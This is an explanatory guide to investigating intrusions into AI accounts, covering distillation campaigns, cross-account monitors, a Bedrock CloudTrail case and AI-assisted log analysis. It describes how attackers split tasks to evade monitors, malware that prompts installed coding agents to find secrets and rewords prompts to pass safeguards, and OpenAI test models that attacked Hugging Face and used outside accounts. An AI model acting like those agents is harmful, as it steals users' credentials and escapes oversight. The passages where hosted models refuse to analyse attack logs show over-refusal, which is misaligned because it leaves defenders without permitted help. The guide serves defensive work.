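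*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on topics such as social engineering and bullying. The service flagged only 1.3% of the English harmless cases, which were deliberately hard. But if one message in a hundred were harmful, only 18–36% of flags would be correct in the three categories that had any false positives. The samples were small and those categories are not jailbreaks, but as with alerts for stolen sessions, most flags can be wrong when the behavior being detected is rare.

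Better classifiers may not solve the problem for researchers. In its September report, Anthropic concedes that a user's intent cannot be reliably identified in highly technical work that could serve good or bad ends. In one of its cases, Anthropic's classifiers did not block a funding application to study poxviruses, because the work was aimed at weakening the virus. The suspicious evidence was in the account, which had a randomly generated email address and logged in through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a count of its flags would have combined the behaviour of all of them.

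### Hidden instructions and connected data

A company can look for theft of an assistant's hidden instructions by searching the assistant's responses for distinctive phrases from them. Volume is of little use for detecting this kind of theft. The company can also add a harmless made-up phrase to the instructions, one that would never appear in a normal answer, and search for that. A match shows that some of the text got out, but it doesn't prove theft, because a curious employee may have asked for the instructions. The search will also miss translations and paraphrases.

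When a model has access to connected data, investigators should check its tool calls. If an account that normally opens a handful of sales documents suddenly searches for passwords, contracts and salaries within ten minutes, the range of searches is suspicious even if every prompt is polite. Splunk's *Suspicious Microsoft 365 Copilot Activities* describes attacks that begin with requests that seem harmless and then escalate. An investigator who starts reading at the first flagged prompt may therefore miss the earlier requests that showed the intruder what data was available.

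Some services, such as Azure AI, can raise an alert when credentials appear in a model's response. According to TechInformed, investigators following Microsoft's playbook look for anyone who lists access keys or changes a deployment within an hour of such an alert. Listing keys right after the alert may mean that an intruder is using the exposed credentials. The company has to replace those credentials even if no suspicious activity follows.

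### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means copying a model's abilities from its answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

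| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it tried to copy | What connected the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
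| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding and use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic found its campaign. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which separate customers would be unlikely to do together.

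The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers, which replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic published an example of the kind of prompt they sent, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, and became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

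Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but if all the exchanges had fallen within a single month, the average would be about 22 a day, roughly a tenth of what the honest user in the earlier example sends. A per-account limit would therefore cut off ordinary customers well before it was low enough to stop the laboratories' average account.

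The figures behind the average vary widely. Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts must have carried at least 3,400 exchanges each. Later figures vary even more. All figures in the next table originate with Anthropic, and the April–June figures for Alibaba come from Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers, as reported by Lawfare.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
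|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |

Zhipu's load may have been higher, because Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same period and does not say how many went through the 273 accounts. A daily limit of 500 would have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but probably few of the others.

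Between its first disclosure and September, Anthropic found further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If a reseller sent as many requests through a stolen API key as through one of Moonshot's accounts, the key's owner would be billed for about six extra requests a day, which would be very hard to spot.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February announcement also argues for export controls on chips. None of the first three companies it accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reached similar conclusions in a joint advisory on distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The advisory is significant support for the accusations, although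 the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data.

The agencies advise AI companies to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and single accounts with the throughput of an enterprise. The second sign is more useful for detecting fraudulent accounts than stolen ones, which may be years old. A sudden change in an established pattern of use is a better sign of a stolen account. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because the campaigns deliberately divide their traffic between several providers.

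### Linking the accounts

Most deployed defences against model copying still analyse one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). Researchers have tried several ways of analysing accounts together, and some have published error rates.

One approach compares a batch of traffic with normal traffic. A program turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the batch's distribution lies from that of ordinary prompts. This can reveal an attack whose prompts look innocent individually but are unusually narrow as a group. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), such a test wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless batches on one benchmark. It detected 65% of batches in which 5% of the queries came from the attack, and all of those with 10% or more. PRADA, an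 older detector designed to monitor single accounts, had a false-alarm rate of 6.7% on the same benchmark and detected an average of only 22.5% of batches containing attack queries. But the benchmark used a simple language-classification task, and real distillation prompts are probably harder to distinguish from a provider's normal traffic.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor to catch attackers who divide a hacking task among several accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups requests with similar meanings, regardless of which account sent them. If a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

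In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. When Brown and colleagues adjusted their monitor to catch 85%, false alarms rose to 4.30%. Even at the lower rate, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them, so for now the method seems better suited to choosing what to investigate than to blocking automatically. Its advantage over ordinary monitors also shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. But the test used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a current model might judge the conversations better.

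Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reused variants of the same prompt even after switching accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, more text stopped improving detection after the first few thousand tokens. An investigator who finds one jailbreak attempt should therefore search for similar prompts in other accounts before spending hours on the rest of that conversation.

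Attackers can still defeat this kind of grouping. Brown's earlier paper, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), found that a monitor reasoning over many separate inputs helped, but attackers could often get past it. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies against attackers whose accounts the provider could not reliably connect. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests, defined as more than 1% of those resembling the attackers' requests or more than 0.5% of the rest. They conclude that a defence needs further evidence, such as reliable links between identities, or has to make new identities costly.

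Searching across accounts also requires the provider to keep sensitive conversations and read them in bulk. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) lists consent, retention and access control among the unsolved problems of its method. It does not establish how common such attacks are in real use, because its researchers had no access to providers' logs.

Analyzing request timing avoids some of these privacy problems because nobody has to read the prompts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the time each request arrives and the time its answer ends. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 keys, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request. Each key switches between busy and idle, but the number of busy keys stays close to eight. With 40 independent customers, that number would vary much more.

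Khilar measures this with a ratio, R, which is the variance of the total number of requests in progress divided by the sum of the variances for the individual keys. If the keys are independent, R is about 1. If each of the 40 keys is busy a fifth of the time, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the sum is 6.4. If the variance of the total is only 0.64, R is 0.1, which suggests that something is making the keys take turns.

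The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Starting from a fifth of the keys in a pool, it ranked the rest within 20 minutes with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several kinds of shared pool. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the pool ranks above a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is chance. The tests included traffic from 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts on a production service. On that traffic, up to 4% of randomly chosen groups of accounts triggered false alarms. When no accounts were known in advance, a search for one type of pool failed.

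Timing works well alongside content-based alarms, which tend to be precise but incomplete. Khilar reports that one content test flagged only 12–31% of the accounts in a campaign, though 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to it. Timing could help find the others, including stolen keys whose owners have noticed nothing, but it cannot show why the keys share a program. A legitimate company that spreads its work over ten of its own keys produces the same pattern, so the provider has to check who owns the keys before disabling them.

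Providers may already do better than the published research. Khilar cites an October 2026 statement in which Anthropic reported banning tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of when they first took part in a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The number of customers wrongly banned depends on how Anthropic defines that rate. If it is a share of all honest accounts, a provider with ten million of them could wrongly ban up to 10,000, but if it is a share of the bans, the number would be a few dozen.

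## Reconstructing what happened, step by step

An alert marks one moment in an intrusion that may have begun weeks earlier and may still be under way. To find out what the intruder did, an investigator collects the records from before and after the alert, puts them in chronological order and works out which data the intruder reached. Some of those records will expire while the team is reading the others, so it helps to decide the order of work in advance.

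### The order of work

The team should copy records before reading them, starting with those that will expire soonest. AWS's event history goes back 90 days, so the entries for an intrusion on 22 September disappear around 21 December. Prompts that a provider deletes after 30 days are more urgent. If the customer cannot export them, it should ask the provider in writing to preserve them, giving the account, the dates and the time zone.

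Response teams also need to copy the disks of infected machines. They often wipe and rebuild a machine, which removes the malware along with most of the evidence of how it arrived. SANS, a security training organisation, argues that a team facing an automated attacker sometimes has to rebuild before it has finished investigating. Copying the disk first lets the team rebuild the machine and still investigate from the copy.

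Next, the investigator sets a time window, from the earliest moment someone could have copied the credential to the moment the team confirmed that it no longer works. The start is often long before the first alert, and the end may be some time after an administrator clicked "revoke". The start date is usually uncertain at first, so the investigator can work backwards from the day of the alert. A quiet week is not a good reason to stop, since heavy use of the leaked key in Permiso's honeypot did not begin until 41 days after the leak.

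Within that window, the investigator lists every action taken with the suspect credential, in every service and region. The list should include refused calls, because they show what the intruder wanted. A search limited to the AI service would miss an attempt to create a new administrator, which could matter more than any of the prompts.

Some of the names in the list may be deceptive. AWS has seen intruders create an ordinary user called "root", which is also the name of the identity with full access that comes with every AWS account. Others have imitated the name of an AWS support role by replacing a lower-case L with a capital i. Intruders have also named users HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS, the phrase CloudTrail records in place of a wrong user name entered at sign-in, so that investigators think AWS has redacted the entry. Investigators can recognize a false root user by the identity's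 type, and can usually recognize a false redaction by finding an earlier record of someone creating the user.

The investigator then matches the list against the sign-in and device records, using shared identifiers and timestamps corrected for clock differences. Each action should have a device that sent it and a sign-in or existing session that permitted it. Actions missing either one deserve the most time.

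To work out what the intruder reached, investigators determine separately what the credential could open, what the intruder did open, and what data left the system. Teams tend to confuse these under pressure. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not establish that no data left the system. A careful report therefore gives the log and dates behind each negative finding, such as "no file downloads in the Activity Feed between 3 and 19 November".

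Finally, the team searches all its other accounts for the same addresses, user agents, invented user names and distinctive prompts. If another account matches, the investigator also has to list that account's actions and may have to move the start of the window earlier.

### Microsoft's scope, context and signal

Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for AI incidents follows a sequence the company calls scope, context and signal. For example, a jailbreak flag might appear on an employee's Copilot prompt at 10:12 on a Tuesday.

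The investigator first establishes who used the AI system, when, and through which services. TechInformed reports that the CopilotActivity table supplies the timeline. The investigator would list everything the employee's account did in Copilot that morning, including prompts that weren't flagged.

To establish context, investigators look at what Copilot opened and whether that fits the user's work. For example, forty salary files are less surprising in a payroll clerk's account than in a designer's. The resources listed in the log show what the playbook calls the "blast radius", and investigators check them against the company's labels for sensitive data.

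The investigator turns to the signals, here the jailbreak flag, only after this. By then she knows whether the account opened anything unusual just after 10:12, and whether it did so at 09:40, before any alert.

This order suits Microsoft's AI records, which start with identity, time and resources instead of prompts. It also helps investigators avoid focusing too narrowly on the alert, since an intruder's most damaging request may be a politely worded one that no classifier flags.

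The method is weaker at identifying who acted, because a replayed session appears in the log under its owner's name. An investigator who suspects a stolen session should therefore add addresses and devices from the sign-in records to the timeline while working on scope. Otherwise, she may attribute two people's actions to one person.

For AI agents, Microsoft adds questions about which agents the company runs, how it has configured them, what data they may use, and whether they used that permission as expected. The playbook includes searches for active agents, agents with tools connected through MCP, and agents that do not require users to sign in. Without sign-ins, the investigator may have to rely on network addresses and tool calls.

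The playbook matches an alert about credentials in a model's response with key listings and deployment changes within the next hour. An assistant might trigger such an alert by repeating a password from a document it has read. The alerts are in one table and Azure administrative operations are in another. If the alert came at 14:05, a key listing at 14:31 would match, but one at 15:20 would not.

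A match may be innocent, because an administrator who reads the alert at 14:10 may list the keys to replace them. The investigator should check who listed the keys and from where before treating the match as an intrusion.

The search will also miss an intruder who waits more than an hour. It covers only Azure operations, so it would miss the use of an exposed GitHub token, which would appear in GitHub's records. Once a team confirms that a credential leaked, it should drop the one-hour limit and search the records of whichever system accepts that credential, up to the time the credential stopped working.

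### A Bedrock case in four log entries

AWS's guide to CloudTrail investigations works through a case from 22 September 2025. The customer's security team had received alerts about failed attempts to manage accounts, console sign-ins without a second factor, and unusual Bedrock calls from another region. The alerts looked unrelated at first.

The credential came from a server, so there was no employee session to examine. Programs on a rented AWS server can call other AWS services without a stored password, because AWS gives the server a role and supplies temporary credentials for that role. The intruder used a flaw in a web application to get the credentials for a role called "webdev". Four log entries show what happened next.

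| Time (UTC) | Call and region | Main fields | What they establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:53:49 | CreateUser, us-east-1 | Role "webdev" and a server's identifier; new user "adm1n"; access denied | Someone with the server's role tried to create a user and failed |
| 15:59:29 | ConsoleLogin, us-east-1 | Same role and server; desktop browser; success; no second factor | Someone opened the AWS web console with the server's role |
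| 17:20:00 | ListFoundationModels, us-east-2 | Same role; same address as the sign-in; console credentials | Someone in a console session looked up the available models |
| 17:25:48 | Converse, us-east-2 | Same role; Amazon Nova Pro; 944 tokens in and 126 out | The model received a prompt and returned an answer |

The first entry identifies both the role and the server the team needs to preserve, because the session's name is the server's identifier. The user name "adm1n", with the number one in place of the letter i, suggests that the intruder wanted a permanent account that a busy administrator would overlook. The attempt to create this user failed because the role lacked permission. The team still has to search for other attempts, including any to create roles or access keys or to attach new permissions.

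The same entry contains a field called ec2RoleDelivery with the value 1.0, which means that the server obtained its credentials through the older version of AWS's metadata service, which doesn't require a token. This shows that the intruder could have stolen the credentials this way, but not that they did, because the web application's own legitimate calls would presumably carry the same value. AWS nonetheless treats the field as confirmation of how the intruder got them. Stronger evidence would have to come from the web server's logs, where the requests that exploited the flaw may still appear. CloudTrail doesn't record the theft, because it covers calls to AWS services and the theft took place before the first of these four calls.

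The second entry shows a role meant for a web server being used from a desktop browser, which is hard to explain as normal operation. AWS identifies the browser as Chrome on Windows 10, but the user agent also contains "Edg/140", which Microsoft Edge adds. This could matter when searching other logs for the same browser. AWS considers a missing second factor a critical gap in a console sign-in, but it is less significant for calls made by a server, which has nobody to approve a prompt.

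The next entry comes 80 minutes later, though AWS describes the gap as nearly two hours. The region has changed from us-east-1 to us-east-2. AWS considers the change almost certainly deliberate and likely meant to evade monitoring. But the intruder might instead have been trying several regions to find a model, and logs from all regions would help show which explanation is right. To account for the 80 minutes, the team should search every service for other actions taken with the same credentials during that time.

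The readOnly field is "true" for the model listing, which means the call looked something up without changing anything. AWS suggests sorting events by this field to separate reconnaissance from harmful actions. This is a useful first sort, but a read-only call can still expose confidential data, so the investigator should review those events too.

The last entry proves that someone used a model. The request allowed an answer of up to 1,024 tokens and the model returned 126, so the limit did not cut the answer short. The record also lacks the field that marks requests made by an AWS service, so someone probably called the model directly.

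#### What ties the events together

AWS says the role, the source address and the ec2RoleDelivery field connect all four events. In the extracts it published, the role and server identifier appear in all four events, but the source address appears only in the second and third, and ec2RoleDelivery only in the first. The full records may contain more.

The second and third events are the most firmly connected, because they share an address and the model listing is marked as using credentials from a console session. The first and second share the role, occurred less than six minutes apart, and show signs of Windows in their user agents. The third and fourth share the role, the region and the service, and also occurred less than six minutes apart. The customer confirmed that this web server had no business reason to use Bedrock, so the final call is unlikely to have been legitimate.

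The role alone would be a poor way to link the calls, because the real web application uses it too. A list of everything "webdev" did that day would include both the intruder's calls and the application's, and the investigator would have to separate them by address, user agent and type of call. The repeated role also doesn't prove that the intruder kept using the same credentials, although AWS says it does. Fresh credentials for the same server would show the same role and identifier. The access key identifier in a full CloudTrail record could help to distinguish one set of credentials from another.

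#### What the missing text would have shown

The team can tell from these four events that someone called Nova Pro once, how many tokens the call used, and which server's role the caller used. The team would need an invocation log to find out what the caller asked.

The team can still reduce the uncertainty. AWS advises identifying every model the role could access, then checking which ones the intruder only listed and which ones returned a response. Billing data and usage charts can reveal further calls. If the server held no medical records and the role had no access to any, the prompt is less likely to have contained them, although the intruder could have pasted in data from elsewhere. A company deciding whether it has to notify anyone should record this conclusion as an inference.

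To understand the wider exposure, the investigator still needs to know why a web server's role could reach Bedrock at all, and which other servers have the same role. If thirty others do, the intruder could get equivalent credentials from any with a similar flaw, even after the company repairs the first server.

### When the credential comes from a browser

The same steps apply when the intruder copies a session from someone's browser, but the evidence moves.

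| Step | Credential from a server | Session from a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Web server logs, a copy of the disk and CloudTrail | A copy of the laptop's disk, browser history, sign-in records and the AI provider's records |
| Open the window | The first request that exploited the flaw | The infection or the sign-in that created the session, whichever came later |
| List actions | By role, server and access key | By user, session, device and address |
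| Compare with normal use | The program's usual calls, which are often repetitive | The employee's work, which varies from day to day |
| Establish what was reached | Everything the role's permissions allow | Chats, uploaded files and connected tools |
| Search elsewhere | Servers with the same role or flaw | Other accounts in the same browser, and colleagues who ran the same download |

The window opens at the infection or the sign-in, whichever came later, because an infostealer cannot copy a session that does not yet exist. But it may have copied an earlier session, so the investigator should check whether the employee was already signed in at the time of infection.

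The following invented timeline shows what a joined record might look like for an employee who used her work account on a home computer.

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:02 | Identity provider | She signs in to the AI service with a second factor |
| Tuesday 19:40 | Browser history | She downloads an unofficial game installer |
| Tuesday 19:46 | Home computer | An unknown program opens the browser's cookie store |
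| Tuesday 19:47 | Home computer | The same program sends about 1 MB to a new domain |
| Thursday 02:13 | AI service | Her account opens old chats from an unfamiliar address |
| Thursday 02:15–02:38 | Tool calls | The account makes 41 searches of the company's documents |
| Thursday 08:58 | AI service | She opens the assistant from her usual address and finds half her allowance gone |

The identity provider's log shows only Monday's sign-in, and the AI service's records show the searches but not how anyone got in. Together, they suggest that someone copied the session on Tuesday evening, and that this person or someone who bought it used it 30 hours later. The records do not identify who used it, and the investigator still has to consider whether the employee herself was working through a VPN at two in the morning.

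The next search should go beyond the AI account, because a program that opened the cookie store at 19:46 could have copied every session in it, including those for email and code repositories. The search should cover every service the person was logged in to, whereas the equivalent search in the Bedrock case covers servers.

A browser session also leaves fewer records in the customer's systems. AWS customers can query their CloudTrail logs themselves, but customers of a chat service depend on whatever the provider exports. An investigator may have to ask the provider whether the requests at 08:02 on Monday and 02:13 on Thursday used the same session.

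Sometimes a credential leaks from an outside service where a user stored it, rather than from the company's servers or its employees' devices. In October 2026 attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the breach affected 1.4% of users of OpenCode's online platform, where some had stored API keys for AI services. Developers then reported unauthorised charges. Searching a developer's laptop might have turned up nothing, because the key leaked from OpenCode's platform. An investigator should therefore list every place where someone stored a key before choosing which machine to examine.

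OpenCode linked the breach to a large-scale distillation attack. Critics replied that nobody had shown what the attackers used the keys for. A developer could not tell from a bill alone, since distillation, resale or a single heavy user could each produce a high charge.

### Using AI to read the logs

The Bedrock case has four important events. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to reconstruct an intrusion with far more events. The intruder was an automated AI agent whose action log contained more than 17,000 entries. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 142 hours, or nearly 18 working days, to read 17,000 entries before trying to connect them.

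Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company ran analysis agents based on a large language model over the whole log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. They also separated actions with real effects from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team first sent the log to leading commercial models through their providers' APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. According to its summary of the company's technical report, their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

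Hugging Face instead ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no outside provider could block the requests. The attacker's data and the credentials in it also stayed inside the company, which would be a good reason to use a local model even if commercial providers hadn't blocked the requests. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

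#### How far to trust the result

The disclosure reports how fast the analysis was, but not how accurate it was. A model that reads 17,000 events may misjudge some of them, and an automated attacker makes this more likely. SANS warns in a course description that such an attacker "leaves behind evidence it partly invented." A model could mistake an invented success for a real one, or dismiss a real theft as a decoy.

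Each line of an AI-written timeline should cite the original events behind it, so that a person can open them. The analyst should confirm important actions in a second log that the intruder could not write to. For instance, if the attacker's log shows a successful download from a database, the database's records should show it too.

An analyst can check a random sample of the events that the model set aside. Suppose the model dismissed 10,000 events as decoys or noise, and the analyst reads 300 of them without finding a mistake. By a common approximation, the upper limit of the error rate is then 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Up to 100 events could still have been wrongly dismissed, including the most serious theft, so any event involving a credential or sensitive data is worth checking individually.

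The analysis model also reads text that the attacker wrote. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that some malware now carries content intended to make AI models refuse to analyse it. An attacker could also write log text to mislead a model, so the analysis agent should work on a copy of the evidence, without the ability to change accounts or contact outside servers. The local model also needs checking. SANS says Hugging Face acknowledged that it had not yet examined its model for hidden behaviour.

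AI cannot make up for alerts that nobody acts on. Hugging Face's first account credited its AI-assisted detection system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. But according to noze's summary of the technical report that followed eleven days later, alerts existed, but nothing raised their severity or combined them during the attack. SANS reports that they arrived over a weekend and no one on call was paged.

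#### Two investigations of one incident

The intruder turned out to be OpenAI models, which the company had been testing for hacking ability. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it could not tell from its logs which model was responsible.

Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how the stolen credentials connected the two companies' investigations. On 19 July, OpenAI linked an attack within its own systems to its tests and began revoking the credentials the attack had exposed. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some that belonged to Hugging Face. Those credentials had already been revoked, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

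Here the search for matching traces spanned two organisations. Each had its own timeline, with different machines and different names for the same events, but the credentials appeared in both. A team that asks outsiders for help should send identifiers they can search for, such as a key's ID or a hash of the key, and not just a description of the attack. It should not send the secret itself.

OpenAI (2026) later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, one as a relay and another to store data. Hugging Face's logs might have shown traffic to some of those services, but the account owners would have had little reason to connect it with their accounts until OpenAI told them.

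#### Smaller teams

Few companies can run a large model on their own machines at short notice. SANS recommends that most companies rent capacity for investigations and put a thin layer of software in front of it, so that the team can change models without rebuilding its tools. The company should approve the arrangement in advance, because buying the capacity and setting it up can take weeks.

SANS also points to Protocol SIFT, a free framework that connects AI agents to more than 200 incident response tools. An analyst can ask in plain language, for example, for a list of the programs that ran on a laptop on Tuesday evening, and the agent chooses and runs the tools. Protocol SIFT is still a proof of concept, so a team should first try it on an old case and compare its answers with an experienced analyst's.

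SANS notes elsewhere that the leading hosted models are usually the most capable, so a local model is not always the better choice. It might make sense to use a hosted model for ordinary sign-in records and a local one for malicious code, passwords and customers' prompts.

### Access programmes for incident responders

Hugging Face's difficulty was common. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) argues that these restrictions hamper incident response in real time while attackers face no such limits. AI companies have responded mainly by loosening safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

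OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident. On 10 August it introduced Daybreak Blue, a tier for defenders that covers incident response, investigations and malware analysis. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), this tier removes the separate filters that screen security requests.

The model itself may still refuse. In OpenAI's test of advanced offensive requests, such as developing chains of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. A model trained for security work, available through a more restricted tier, completed 95%. The test is weak evidence about log analysis, which mostly involves explaining commands that someone has already run, and OpenAI published no refusal rate for that work. An investigator can measure it by submitting the log of an old incident.

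Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has a tier called Defense Access that covers incident response and malware analysis. Both organisations and individuals can apply, but they do not need it for ordinary alert triage. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four days from first reconnaissance to full attack, so a company that applies after the first refusal could spend half that time waiting for a decision.

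Approval may not be enough on its own. On business plans such as Claude Enterprise, an administrator also has to assign the access to the right people, which is easy to forget until an analyst is refused. Anthropic warns that some permitted work will still be blocked, and it can narrow or withdraw access.

Applicants must use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. These rules protect accounts that are especially attractive to thieves, but they also prevent a response team from storing an emergency key and using it months later.

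The programme requires data retention, although some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid it for internal work. When a team sends evidence to Claude, Anthropic will therefore usually store it, including any customer data or credentials in the log. The team can first replace each secret with a consistent label, so that the model can still follow one credential through the timeline.

Outside investigators need a separate approval, because the standard one covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A consultancy that wants to use this access to investigate clients' incidents has to register the service with Anthropic, which aims to decide in about a week. A company that relies on an outside response firm should ask whether the firm already has this approval.

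Both companies have also tried to reach defenders who lack specialist staff. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those protecting essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to build its most capable models into the incident response products that hospitals and utilities already use. A small hospital might then not need to build its own analysis system, but its staff would still need to preserve the logs and check the product's timeline.

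## Deciding whether the owner or an intruder was at work

A complete timeline can show that an employee's account made 41 searches at two in the morning without showing who made them. Lin gives an example in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. A spreadsheet disappears from Bill's computer at a defence contractor, and network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. Susan says she did nothing to it. She may be lying or have forgotten, or someone may have tricked or impersonated her, and the network records fit all of these explanations.

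An investigator should list every possible explanation for the suspicious prompts, then look for evidence that rules some of them out.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Device | Sign-in records | Model logs | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief replaying a token | Perhaps traces of an infostealer, but no matching activity when the prompts arrived | No new sign-in, or an old session on a new device | Requests from another address or browser | Records showing that the owner's own browser or agent sent every request |
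| A thief working through the infected device | Malware, a proxy or a remote-control tool running at the time | The usual device and address | Prompts unrelated to the owner's work | Proof that the device was off or offline |
| The owner misusing the system | The owner's browser or agent in use | An ordinary sign-in | Prompts that follow on from the owner's earlier chats | Proof that the owner had no access to any device, and had left no program running |
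| An authorised tester | Testing tools on a known machine | The tester's account, or one set aside for tests | Systematic variations on one request | No approved test covers the account, dates and method |
| A shared or resold account | Nothing unusual on the owner's device | Several devices, often present for months | Unrelated topics, perhaps in different styles | One device, with one user, accounts for all the activity |
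| A scheduled job | An entry in a task scheduler, or a program on a server | No interactive sign-in | Similar prompts at regular times | The requests continue after the owner stops every job |
| The owner's agent exceeding its task | The agent's program starts the actions | The owner's session or a stored token | A reasonable request, then tool calls that it did not require | No agent had access to the account |
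| The owner's agent following text it read | The same as above | The same as above | A file or web page containing instructions, opened just before the actions | The actions began before the agent read any outside text |

More than one explanation can be true at once. An employee who shares her login with a colleague may also have an infected laptop, so confirming that the colleague used the account does not rule out an infection.

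The last column is for facts that rule out an explanation, which are rarer than facts that only make it less likely. Some come from how the company set up its accounts. For example, if the service accepts connections only from the company's own addresses, the investigator can rule out replay from an outside machine, unless the intruder also had a way into the company's network.

Resold accounts are hard to judge because an owner who sold access has a good reason to claim it was stolen. The age of the extra devices helps, since a thief's device usually appears suddenly, while a buyer's may have been on the account since the week it was opened.

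### Prompts sent from the owner's own device

A matching device and address don't prove that the owner wrote the prompts, because malware can send prompts through an AI agent that the owner has already installed. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) describes malicious updates to popular npm packages, including nx. When a developer installed an update, a script checked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line agents. It then prompted any agent it found to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets, such as GitHub tokens and cloud passwords.

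The provider's log of such an attack would presumably show a request to locate passwords, sent from the developer's real account and machine. But the attackers reused their wording. Researchers found at least four versions of the prompt, which the attackers kept revising to get past the agents' safeguards. If a provider finds the same long prompt in the accounts of hundreds of unrelated developers, it is very unlikely that each of them wrote it.

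Other malware has used the same method. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer, describes how the malware uses installed AI tools to look for more secrets. Pillar Security reports that a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code silently started Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro with the fewest restrictions and told them to collect keys.

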